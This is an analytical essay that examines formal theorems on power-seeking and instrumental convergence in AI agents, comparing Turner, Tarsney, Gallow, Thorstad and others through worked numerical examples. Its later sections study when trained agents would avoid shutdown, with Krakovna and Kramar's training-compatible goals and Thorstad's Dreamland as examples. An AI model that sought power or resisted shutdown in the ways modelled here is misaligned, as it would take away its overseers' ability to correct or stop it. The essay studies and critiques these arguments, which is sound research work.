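Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), gives a version of this about careers in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. You can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still lets you go to college afterward. Trade school gives you more power, since it leaves all three careers open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, two thirds of people do best to go straight to college.

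Suppose the best career requires college and is worth 10 per step, while school itself is worth nothing. At γ = 0.9, going straight to college is worth 81, and going to trade school first is worth 72.9. At γ = 0.99, the values are 980.1 and 970.3. As γ approaches 1, the loss from going to trade school first approaches 10, the reward for one step of the best career, while both totals grow without limit. The loss therefore disappears from the long-run average, but any agent that discounts will still go straight to college.

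The story matches 1/3 and 2/3 only because the careers alone have rewards. Suppose trade school and college also get independent uniform rewards, and γ approaches 1. Some people who want a college career now like trade school more than that career, so they go to trade school first. These people are one sixth of the total, and another third want the trade career, so half of all people choose trade school and college no longer has a majority.

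The example also doesn't show that agents generally avoid power. When only careers carry rewards, the choice of route depends on how many careers each one opens up that the other doesn't reach sooner. If trade school led to eight careers of its own and college to two, 80% of people would start with trade school.

TurnTrout concludes that there can be no theorem that agents simply seek out the states with the most power, because some of those states are too far out of the way. Any prediction has to account for where the agent starts. In the comments on the post, Vanessa Kosoy suggests that an agent may still have reason to take a longer route through a powerful state, because from there it may be able to find another way to its goal if its model of the environment turns out to be slightly wrong. This conjecture is about randomly drawn environments and agents that are uncertain about the world,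 whereas the theorems assume that the agent knows its environment exactly.

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal also has a reason to go where its options are greatest. Turner and colleagues describe an agent given a series of random tasks, with enough time between them to reach any state. Between tasks, it should move to the state with the highest average optimal value, which they use to define POWER. Once it knows its task, it should take the shortest good route.

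An agent can be short-sighted because it can only plan a few steps ahead, or because it discounts distant rewards heavily. A commenter on the post expected short-sighted agents to gain more from seeking power, and TurnTrout replied that this is right for the first kind. Gaining power is a good rule of thumb for such an agent, because it can't yet see which route leads to its goal. The second kind can see the whole route, but has less reason to travel far for more options.

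### Checking delay and upkeep

1. Find out whether the agent maximises a long-run average or discounts. For an average, ignore everything that happens only finitely often, but keep upkeep. For a discounting agent, a claim that holds only for "γ close enough to 1" needs an actual rate and an actual number of steps.
2. Work out how much weight is left for the final outcomes. Twenty steps of delay at γ = 0.99 leave 82%. If upkeep then takes one step in ten, about 74% remains.
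3. Ask what the agent earns during the other 26%. With two outcomes on the right and independent uniform rewards everywhere, the chance of going right is about 62%. If travel and upkeep earn nothing, it is about 49%, and the majority is gone.
4. See whether the agent can reach any of the outcomes in the larger set sooner by another route. If it can, don't count them in favour of the longer one. In the career example, this leaves trade school with one career and college with two.

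## Side effects: options lost, risks run and responses provoked

Delay and upkeep use up an agent's time. Gaining an option can also change what else is possible. Someone who takes a job abroad can no longer live near their parents, and a shop that starts selling jewellery attracts thieves. Tarsney's decision trees suit such cases because they represent an agent's options as lotteries over final outcomes, so a danger or another person's reaction appears as a change in the probabilities.

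### Four ways for one set of lotteries to exceed another

An agent in one of these trees can choose between two plans by tossing a coin, so its set of lotteries also contains every mixture of the two. Tarsney compares two branches by their sets of lotteries and defines four senses in which one set can be larger.

| Relation | What the larger set contains | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
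| Inclusion | Every lottery in the smaller set, and more | More likely to take the larger set |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the smaller set, with room around each in every direction | Almost certain to take the larger set |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the smaller set with the outcomes rearranged, and more | At least as likely to take the larger set |
| Permuted interiority | Such a copy, with room around it in every direction | More likely to take the larger set |

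Tarsney calls instrumental convergence weak when the claim is "at least as likely", strict when it is "more likely" and absolute when it is "almost certain". A random agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties by chance. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally.

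Proposition 1 compares a set of lotteries with a larger set that contains it. No agent does worse with the larger set, because it still includes the agent's favorite lottery from the smaller one. This property is called option monotonicity. Some agents do better. The larger set has a lottery that the smaller one lacks, and because the smaller set contains all mixtures of its own lotteries, some utility function ranks the new lottery above everything in the smaller set. So does every utility function close enough to that one, and together these functions have positive probability. The remaining agents are indifferent between the two sets and choose at random.

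Suppose an agent can go left to get A, or go right and choose between A, B and C. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, four favour going right and two produce a tie. If the assignment is random and ties are broken at random, the agent goes right with probability five in six. If going right lowered utility even slightly, the agent would go left in the tied cases, and the probability would fall to four in six.

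Interiority (Proposition 2) rules out such ties, because any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally can shift a little probability towards an outcome it prefers.

Proposition 3 concerns permuted inclusion and needs the symmetry between outcomes. Swapping outcomes turns each goal under which the smaller set is better than its copy into one under which the copy is better, so random agents split evenly between the two. By option monotonicity, adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it worse, but it may not change the split either. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (½, ⅓, ⅙), while going down offers a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and every agent with the opposite preference goes down, with or without the extra lottery.

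Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) breaks such ties. Some agents only just prefer the smaller set to its copy. The larger set also contains lotteries around that copy, so these agents can find a slightly better lottery there and prefer the larger set instead.

Propositions 3 and 4 hold only for pairwise swaps of outcomes, though Tarsney states them for any permutation. Suppose going down offers just one lottery, which rotates all three probabilities by one place. The table gives expected utilities for agents that like two of the outcomes equally and dislike the third.

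| Utilities of outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Up: ½, ⅓, ⅙ | Down: ⅙, ½, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3/6 | 5/6 |

Two of the three agents go up, even though the two sides are exact copies. Among agents that like only one outcome, two of three go down. A distribution concentrated near either kind of goal meets all of Tarsney's conditions, so a random agent is not necessarily equally likely to go up or down. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only pairwise swaps in their definition of a copy, and Tarsney's proofs are valid with the same restriction.

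A drawback of the restriction is that equal power in this sense does not carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, one swap turns ½, ⅓, ⅙ into ⅓, ½, ⅙, and another turns that into ⅙, ½, ⅓. Random agents split evenly at each step, but not between ½, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙, ½, ⅓.

### Staying alive without affecting anything

Tarsney's argument for survival is that a living agent could always do nothing. This assumes free disposal, meaning that the agent's mere presence changes nothing. But its presence often affects what people do. People who rely on a machine don't build a replacement while it is running, and people who fear it take precautions. The surviving agent then can't choose the lottery that would have followed its destruction, so Proposition 1 does not apply.

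*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a formal case in which an agent prefers not to survive. In its model, a dead agent receives no further observations or rewards, which is worth the same as a reward of 0 for ever. If no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't 0 avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. But if all rewards are negative, the same agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

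For example, suppose the best life open to the agent earns 0.7 per step. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same life earns −0.3 per step. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here the value of death stays at 0. Every way of staying alive, including doing nothing, is now worth less than death.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* raises a more general obstacle. It distinguishes "small world" from "grand world" decisions. In a grand-world decision, outcomes are described in enough detail that each can follow from only one act. Being dead and being alive but idle are then different outcomes, and an agent may care about the difference. Neither side's lotteries can include the other's, so inclusion and interiority never hold. Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world decisions.

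The permuted relations can still hold. Suppose destruction leads to one outcome and survival allows a choice of nine others. Survival then offers nine permuted copies of destruction's one outcome, and nine in ten random agents prefer to survive, if none of them is indifferent between outcomes. This result covers only a majority of agents, whereas the argument that a survivor could always do nothing was supposed to cover all of them.

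### Information that cannot be ignored

Tarsney's argument that free information never shrinks an agent's set of lotteries is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: before making a decision, it is never worse to make a free observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof. Let Cr(p) be the probability that the agent gives to answer p before looking, and EU(a | p) the expected utility of act a given that answer. Then

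looking: sum over answers p of Cr(p) × (the maximum over acts a of EU(a | p))

not looking: the maximum over acts a of (the sum over answers p of Cr(p) × EU(a | p))

An agent that looks before acting can pick the best act for each answer. It can also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer, which is worth exactly as much as acting without looking, so looking cannot be worse.

Suppose an agent can bet $1 on a horse to win $1, and a tipster is equally likely to predict a win or a loss. The horse wins 80% of the time after a favourable tip and 40% of the time after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the agent wins an average of 20 cents by betting. With the tip, it bets only when the tip is favourable and wins an average of 30 cents. If it hears the tip and bets regardless, it still wins an average of 20 cents.

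Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases in which free information leaves people worse off. In one, a reader can find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6, a reader who finds out will choose the biography and get 6 instead of 10. The reader could still choose the novel but can no longer read it unspoiled, because nobody can decide to forget the ending. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that learning an answer doesn't change what an act is worth.

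In another of Schwarz's cases, you will choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by the odds you gave before looking.

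Looking and then taking the white box is still worth $1 from that earlier standpoint. But your later self will not carry out that plan, so having it as an option does not help you. The example assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause.

Ahmed and Salow add a case involving imprecise perception. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in 60 directions, and a glance locates it only to within one step either way. You may pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same for one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, your glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the even ticket and lose. The same happens at every position, so you do better by not looking and not betting. The case assumes, controversially, that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that your evidence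 was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and utilities. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise.

### How much risk the extra options justify

Tarsney describes an agent that can stay in its present position or gamble on reaching a more powerful one, with probability p of ending up with a bad outcome instead. Let the three values be V(now), V(power) and V(bad). The gamble is worthwhile if

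(1 − p) × V(power) + p × V(bad) > V(now)

and so if p is below the break-even probability

p* = (V(power) − V(now)) / (V(power) − V(bad))

If power raises the value from 5 to 7 and the bad outcome is worth 0, p* is 2/7, or about 29%.

Inclusion alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept any risk. If its favourite outcome is already available, V(power) equals V(now) and p* is 0. In the earlier choice between having only A and having A, B and C, each of the six goals assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in a different order. If the bad outcome is worth −10, p* is 0 for the two goals where A is worth 10, 25% for the two where it is worth 5, and 50% for the two where it is worth 0. At a risk of 30%, an agent would take the gamble under only two of the six goals.

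To see the effect on a large population, let an agent's present outcome and n new ones have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the bad outcome be worth 0 to everyone. The agent gambles if its present outcome is worth less than (1 − p) times the best new one. Since the present outcome is uniform, the chance of this is just the average of that threshold:

share that gambles = (1 − p) × n/(n + 1)

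| New outcomes | No risk | 10% risk | 30% risk | Risk at which half gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 60% | 46.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 63.6% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 69.3% | 49.5% |

However many outcomes the agent could gain, a risk of one half or more puts the majority against gambling.

These figures assume that every goal ranks the bad outcome as the worst possible. Suppose instead that its utility is another independent draw, and that an agent that gambles gives up its present outcome. The share that gambles is then (1 − p) × n/(n + 1) + p/2, which is never below one half, because goals that rank the "bad" outcome highly offset those that rank it low.

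Interiority does guarantee some tolerance of risk. Suppose that, starting from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent can shift probability δ from its worst outcome to its best. Let D be the difference in utility between those two outcomes. Power then gains it at least δ × D, while V(power) − V(bad) cannot exceed D. Therefore

p* ≥ (δ × D)/D = δ

This holds for every bad outcome and every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A fixed utility penalty has no such bound, because an agent whose utilities barely differ gains less than the penalty. With a risk, the possible loss shrinks along with the possible gain as the agent's utilities get closer together.

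Suppose the agent now faces three equally likely outcomes, and power would let it shift 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, power raises the expected value from 5 to 6. If the bad outcome is worth 0, p* is 1/6, well above 0.1.

The guarantee is weak when there are many outcomes, though. An agent can shift probability δ away from its worst outcome only if that outcome has a probability of at least δ. For this to hold whatever the agent's goal, every outcome needs a probability of at least δ in every lottery of the smaller set. With n outcomes, δ therefore cannot exceed 1/n, so with a thousand outcomes the guaranteed tolerance is at most one in a thousand.

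Some agents will risk far more than the bound, especially for what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and failure brings its worst outcome, worth 0, then p* is 1 − V(now). An agent that expects 0.2 without power accepts a risk of up to 80%, while one that expects 0.95 accepts at most 5%. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the costs are very high.

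### Opening some doors and closing others

Tarsney grants that most choices, perhaps all, rule out some options. For example, pursuing power may rule out a quiet private life. Inclusion fails if even one option is lost, but permuted inclusion can still hold if one of the new options can stand in for the lost one.

Suppose a promotion opens six options, closes two and leaves twelve as they were. If each of the twenty is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, then

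- 30% of agents gain, because their favourite is new
- 10% lose, because their favourite has gone
- 60% are indifferent, because they keep their favourite either way.

Agents that gain from the promotion outnumber those that lose by three to one, as the theorems predict. If the promotion carries any cost, however small, the indifferent agents decline it, and at least 70% of all agents are then against it. The twelve unchanged options do not affect the three-to-one ratio, but they determine how many agents a small cost can turn against the promotion.

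An agent that loses its favourite option benefits from new ones only if at least one is better than the best it has left. If the lost option was worth 10 to the agent and the best remaining one is worth 6, adding a hundred options worth 6 or less makes no difference. A result based on counting goals can still hold after an option is lost, even though the agents who wanted that option will resist losing it.

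### Why no single scale of power predicts choices

When each of two situations offers something that the other lacks, it would be convenient to give each a power score and predict that agents will tend towards the higher one. Proposition 5 rules this out. Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of power. With four outcomes, they are:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
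- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Every easy-to-please agent takes the veto, and every hard-to-please agent takes the boost. Both populations treat the four outcomes alike. They don't quite meet Tarsney's conditions, because they exclude all other goals, but distributions that do meet the conditions can come as close to these populations as one likes. A scale that ranks either option above the other is wrong about one population, and a scale that ranks them equal is wrong about both, because each population has a strong preference.

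Tarsney considers one natural score, which averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give that set. The veto and the boost both score exactly 31/48. Independent uniform utilities also produce an even split, because they make easy-to-please agents as common as hard-to-please ones. Predicting more than that requires knowing something about the shape of the agents' goals, though not necessarily which outcomes they favour.

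### If the benefit is there by definition

Gallow notes that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition, just as cost-free birthday candles would be. If power instead means having more options, Gallow finds its usefulness less clear, because more options take longer to think about and other people may resent whoever has them.

Gallow also distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it, as does Thorstad. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take a lot of time and might well fail.

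Unlike the notion of power that Gallow calls trivial, inclusion and interiority don't depend on the agent's ends. Tarsney still considers whether Propositions 1 and 2 are too trivial to be interesting, and answers that they also show that some agents would give something up or run a risk for power. The break-even formula supports this answer for interiority, since every agent that has preferences will accept a small enough risk. The charge of triviality is stronger for inclusion, because the only guarantee for all agents is that free options do no harm, and some agents would give up nothing to have them.

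Gallow's results partly match the theorems. Gallow draws the utility of each possible world independently, with the same average and an equal chance of falling above or below it. Any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one. But when agents make a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later.

Suppose each agent sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one agent in five likes the first prize best, so 80% wait. This matches the fraction n/(n + 1), where n = 4 is the number of later prizes. It is also consistent with agents splitting evenly between any two complete plans, because four of the five plans begin with waiting.

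A bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk death. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game is limited to two rounds and each of its five possible endings has an independent uniform utility, about 63% of agents choose roulette in the first round. About 51% still do if both ways of dying are worth 0 to every agent, because surviving the first round makes available endings that they may prefer to stopping at once.

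### When other people respond

So far, the agent has faced fixed probabilities, but the lotteries available to it also depend on how other people behave. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but would lose it if the others stopped giving way. If gaining an ability makes others stop giving way to the agent, its new set of lotteries may not include all the old ones.

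The economist Schelling (1980) collects cases of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. If he does, he forfeits $5,000. Suppose that without the bet the seller would have held out for $19,000, and the buyer would have gained $1,000. With the bet, paying $19,000 would leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who knows this and has made no commitment of his own does best to accept $16,000, and the buyer gains $4,000.

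The bet makes every price above $16,000 worse for the buyer and improves none of his options, so he gains only through the seller's response.

Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, uses the example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would prefer not to be able to open the safe. With some illustrative values for the cashier:

| | Robbers stay away | Robbers come |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot open the safe | 10 | 0 |
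| Can open the safe | 10 | 4 |

Option monotonicity establishes only that, within each column, being able to open the safe does no harm. But if robbers come only when the cashier can open the safe, the relevant comparison is between 10 without that ability and 4 with it. The cashier is then worse off for being able to open the safe, even though opening it at gunpoint is the right choice.

Merely offering someone an option can remove an outcome they had before. Without a dinner invitation, you are absent by default, but once you are invited, you can be absent only by refusing. Velleman points out that you may sensibly accept the invitation and still wish it had never come. A modeller who records both kinds of absence as "not at dinner" will miss this loss, because the invited guest will appear to have every option the uninvited one had.

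Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) shows how the capacity to attack can hurt whoever has it. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Each would prefer that nobody shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other will. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, striking by surprise 0.5, being struck by surprise −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose also that either side may attack by mistake or irrationally when it means to hold back, the householder with probability 0.2 and the burglar with probability 0.6.

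If the burglar means to hold back, the values for the householder are:

| | Plan to attack | Plan to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Householder can achieve surprise | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Householder visibly cannot | 0 | 0.08 |

A householder who can achieve surprise does better by attacking, whatever the burglar plans to do. The burglar foresees this and attacks too, so both get a payoff of 0. A householder who can't achieve surprise gains nothing by attacking a burglar who plans to hold back. Both can then settle on holding back, which gives the householder an expected payoff of 0.08. Schelling concludes that a side can benefit from reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even from improving the enemy's warning system at its own expense.

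In all these cases except the dinner invitation, giving up an option helps only if other people know it is gone. If the seller hasn't heard of the buyer's bet, the bet only limits the buyer, and if robbers don't know that the cashier can't open the safe, they are as likely to try to rob it as before. The secret ballot works because everyone knows that voters can't prove how they voted, which makes threatening or bribing them pointless.

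### A worked check

A pharmacy is deciding whether to stock a drug with a high street value. Each day is currently worth 50 to the pharmacy, and nobody tries to rob it.

1. List what disappears as well as what becomes possible. With the drug in stock, the owner can no longer leave the shop unattended at lunch. If that costs 2 a day and sales bring in 8, a day without a robbery is worth 56.
2. Calculate the break-even risk. If a day with a robbery is worth −150, p* is (56 − 50)/(56 + 150), or about 2.9%.
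3. Estimate the risk as it will be once others know about the new option. The present rate of 0 is the wrong figure. If thieves would try their luck on 4% of days, the pharmacy should not stock the drug.
4. See whether visibly giving up part of the option would change the response. Suppose a time-lock that staff cannot override slows down sales and reduces the value of a normal day to 54. The break-even risk falls to 4/204, or about 2%. If a sign about the lock brings robberies down to 0.5% of days, stocking the drug is worthwhile after all.

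## Which goals are counted, and whether they share a cost

The theorems about optimal policies count goals in complete orbits, so the goals they count cannot all share a cost. A robbery is a loss for any pharmacy owner, for example, but the orbit of any goal that ranks robbery as the worst outcome also contains goals that rank it as the best.

### Why a closed class has no shared cost

The toll at the fork is a shared cost that breaks closure. In a closed class, no state can be worse than another under every goal, because swapping their rewards reverses the ranking. Every state also has the same average reward over a whole orbit, because it receives each reward equally often. For example, if the rewards on three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, each outcome averages 5.

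Time is the only burden the model places on all goals alike. The layout and the discount rate determine how much weight the intermediate states get, and permuting the rewards changes neither. Whether those states are good or bad depends on the goal. The symmetry Tarsney requires between outcomes rules out a shared cost in the same way.

Now charge every goal the same price of 3 for outcomes B and C, and leave A free:

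| Values of A, B, C before the price | After the price | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5 | 10, 2, −3 and 10, −3, 2 | left |
| 5, 10, 0 and 5, 0, 10 | 5, 7, −3 and 5, −3, 7 | right |
| 0, 10, 5 and 0, 5, 10 | 0, 7, 2 and 0, 2, 7 | right |

Right still wins four of the six goals, but the theorem no longer applies. Swapping A and B in the first goal gives 2, 10, −3, which isn't in the table, so condition 2 of Lemma B.7 fails. Turner and Tadepalli allow classes that aren't closed under permutation, and define a goal's orbit as those of its permutations that belong to the class, so there are now three orbits of two goals, one for each row, instead of one orbit of six. "Most" requires right to win at least as many goals as left in every orbit, but left wins both goals in the first.

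A modeller can restore closure by letting values be any real numbers. Subtracting 3 from B and C then leaves the class as a whole unchanged, so the theorem applies again. But the partner of 10, 2, −3 is still 2, 10, −3. Before the subtraction, these goals were 10, 5, 0 and 2, 13, 0. Anyone who thinks that values run from 0 to 10 has no reason to count the partner, because 13 is outside that range.

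To apply a theorem when goals share a cost, a modeller has to choose what to permute. The main choices are whole histories, the features of outcomes, and every feature except the cost.

### Goals over whole histories

A goal can assign a value to a whole history, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. "Pay the toll, then reach B" is then a single history with its own value, and a closed class contains as many goals that rank it first as goals that rank it last. The toll therefore can't reduce the number of goals in the class that favor going right. Delay can't either, since a goal can give any value to a history with a long wait.

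Adding a cost to one side can increase the share of goals for which that side is best. Suppose one history lies on the left and two on the right, and each history's value is drawn independently from the same distribution. Going right is then best for two thirds of goals. If the agent has to pay a toll on the right, in cash or by card, each history there splits into two. Four of the five histories are now on the right, so going right is best for 80% of goals.

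If goals can also depend on the agent's own actions, the tendency disappears, as Turner pointed out on AXRP. After going left, the agent can still press buttons that do nothing, and each sequence of presses makes a different history. If the same number of actions is available at every step, both first moves lead to equally many histories. The toll doesn't change this count either.

Counting histories thus gives either a stronger tendency or none, and the cost doesn't affect the result in either case. This way of counting suits someone who has no idea what an agent might value, including whether it objects to the cost.

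### Goals over features

People seldom specify a reward separately for every possible observation. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider goals that assign a weight to each kind of item in *Montezuma's Revenge*:

reward = sum over items of (weight of the item) × (number of that item held at the end)

The items are keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays in the first room ends up with one key or nothing. A player who leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. Swapping the key with each of the other items in turn gives three copies of the outcomes of staying, all of them among the outcomes of leaving. If goals can assign any weights to the four items, at least three times as many goals in each orbit favour leaving as favour staying.

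In another version, the weights are all positive and all different, and the player can explore three more rooms. Turner and Tadepalli again argue by exchanging the weights of the key and the sword. But the inventories they list outside the first room include a sword and a key together, which scores higher than a key alone under every positive weighting. Leaving is therefore best for every goal, even without the exchange argument. Agreement between goals can thus strengthen a result as well as weaken it. Exchanging positive weights also leaves them positive, so a class of goals that all give every item positive weight can be closed under such exchanges.

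Adding a feature that has a negative weight in every goal breaks this closure. Suppose the player can carry only one item, must leave the key behind when going out, and always loses a life on the way. Suppose also that each goal assigns the items weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, and assigns a lost life a weight of −5.

If all five weights can swap places, leaving is better in 90 of the 120 arrangements. No theorem guarantees this, because every outcome outside the room now includes a lost life, and swapping features can't turn an outcome with only a key into one with a sword and a lost life. The count is also not very useful, because the player gains from losing a life in 96 of the 120 arrangements.

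The remaining possibility is to hold the weight of a lost life fixed and permute only the weights of the items. This leaves 24 arrangements, and the result depends on the size of the cost:

| Cost of a lost life | Leaving better | Staying better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Between 4 and 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Between 7 and 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Above 9 | 0 | 24 |

The remaining goals are closed under the remaining permutations, so condition 2 holds. The cost now appears in the comparison of options, and this is the only one of the three methods that treats a known cost as a cost. The majority still holds if the copy costs no more than the original. Otherwise, the modeller has to count the goals that favour each option.

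### Goals that fit the training

Training also limits which goals are plausible. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is drawn at random from the set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training, so the agent may run past a coin placed elsewhere.

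This set isn't closed under all permutations, because swapping the rewards of two training states can make the trained behaviour suboptimal. Krakovna and Kramar therefore permute only the rewards of states that never occurred in training. They consider a new state where one action shuts the agent down and the others keep it running. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can keep returning to a recurrent state and collect that state's reward each time.

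Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state. Leaving out a factor of γ common to both sides, shutdown can be optimal only if

reward of shutdown ≥ V × reward of the recurrent state

Suppose the agent first reaches the recurrent state on its second step and returns every two steps. At γ = 0.9, V is about 4.7. If shutdown is worth 10 and the recurrent state 2, the agent shuts down, because continuing is worth only about 9.5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and continuing about 47, so the agent continues. Swapping the rewards always changes a preference for shutdown into a preference for continuing when V is above 1, which here requires γ above about 0.62.

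If n reachable recurrent states have a V above 1, there are n such exchanges, and each puts the high reward on a different state. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine such states the share is at least 90%. Their theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return from the new state to any training state.

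The exchanges must also not change the value of any unseen state that an action could lead to from a training state, unless the modeller judges fit only by the recorded training data. Suppose an action that the trained agent never takes would lead from a training state to an unseen state worth 0. Exchanging that 0 with a 10 from another unseen state could make that action the best one, and the new goal would then no longer fit the training.

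The assumption that rewards are never negative excludes many costs. Suppose staying active is burdensome enough that the reward is −3 for each visit to the recurrent state and −2 for shutdown. The agent shuts down, because continuing is worth about −14. If the two rewards are exchanged, shutdown is worth −3 and continuing about −9.5, so the agent still shuts down. Adding a constant to every reward to make them all positive would change the problem, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

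Training can also give goals a shared cost. Krakovna and Kramar start from goals made up of favoured and disfavoured features, which they turn into a reward function for simplicity. If an agent learned a weight for damage as one of these features, that weight applies in new states too. Reversing it there would also reverse it in the training states, where it would conflict with the agent's behaviour. The modeller should then hold the weight of damage fixed and permute only what training left open. If a goal is instead a separate number for each state, an agent that learned to avoid damage in training may be equally likely to value or avoid it in a state it has never seen.

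### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the number of states an option leads to may not track its value, even when no cost is involved. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do by staying active. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as staying active for most goals.

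Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two replies, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second reply, but points out that it abandons the style of argument that made shutdown unattractive, which relied on counting shutdown as one state among many.

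The share of agents that enter Dreamland depends heavily on whether they value its states independently. Suppose there are three active outcomes and one shutdown state, all with independent uniform values between 0 and 1, and the time spent reaching them doesn't matter. Then 75% of agents stay active. If 97 dream states with independent values replace shutdown, 97% of agents enter Dreamland. If each agent values all 97 alike, only 25% enter. Slight differences between the dream states raise this share only a little. If each is worth a common value plus a bonus of at most 0.05, no more than 30% of agents enter, however many dream states there are.

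The second reply also implies that the class of goals is not closed under permutation. If every goal in a class values all dream states equally, swapping the value of one dream state with that of an active outcome usually produces a goal outside the class. Similarity between outcomes therefore raises the same difficulty as a shared cost, because all the goals agree on both and a permutation can remove that agreement.

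A defender can repair the count by merging outcomes that the agent would value equally. Shutdown and Dreamland then each count as one outcome, and staying active counts as however many outcomes the agent distinguishes. The tendency may well survive, but it now depends on a judgement about what agents care about, which nobody can determine from the map of states. Dreamland doesn't undermine results where the larger set contains the old options themselves, because those results don't rely on counting goals.

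### Goals the agent does not have

In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 in the room on the right produces an agent that goes right. Swapping it instead with a 2 in the room on the left produces one that goes left. But Thorstad calls facts about the swapped values "motivationally inert", because the original agent acts on its own values.

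Thorstad considers the most natural argument for why the permuted goals are relevant, which is that the agent could easily have had other values. A slightly different design or training environment might have produced one of the permuted goals, so if there are many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Whether this is true depends on how agents acquire values, which Turner and colleagues' model doesn't represent.

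Thorstad draws a comparison with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Permuting these values gives a person who values robbing at 1 and helping at −100. Such people may exist, but Thorstad doesn't think it is mere luck that someone doesn't become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. With 99 possible crimes, the share would rise to 99%, but the longer list would hardly make anyone more likely to become a criminal.

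Thorstad's objection is convincing about people, whose upbringing gives them many values in common, but less decisive about an agent whose training we understand poorly. Krakovna and Kramar's model provides part of what Thorstad finds missing, because it lets training exclude goals. But it treats the rewards of states not seen in training as interchangeable, so Thorstad's objection still applies to those states.

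### A default under ignorance

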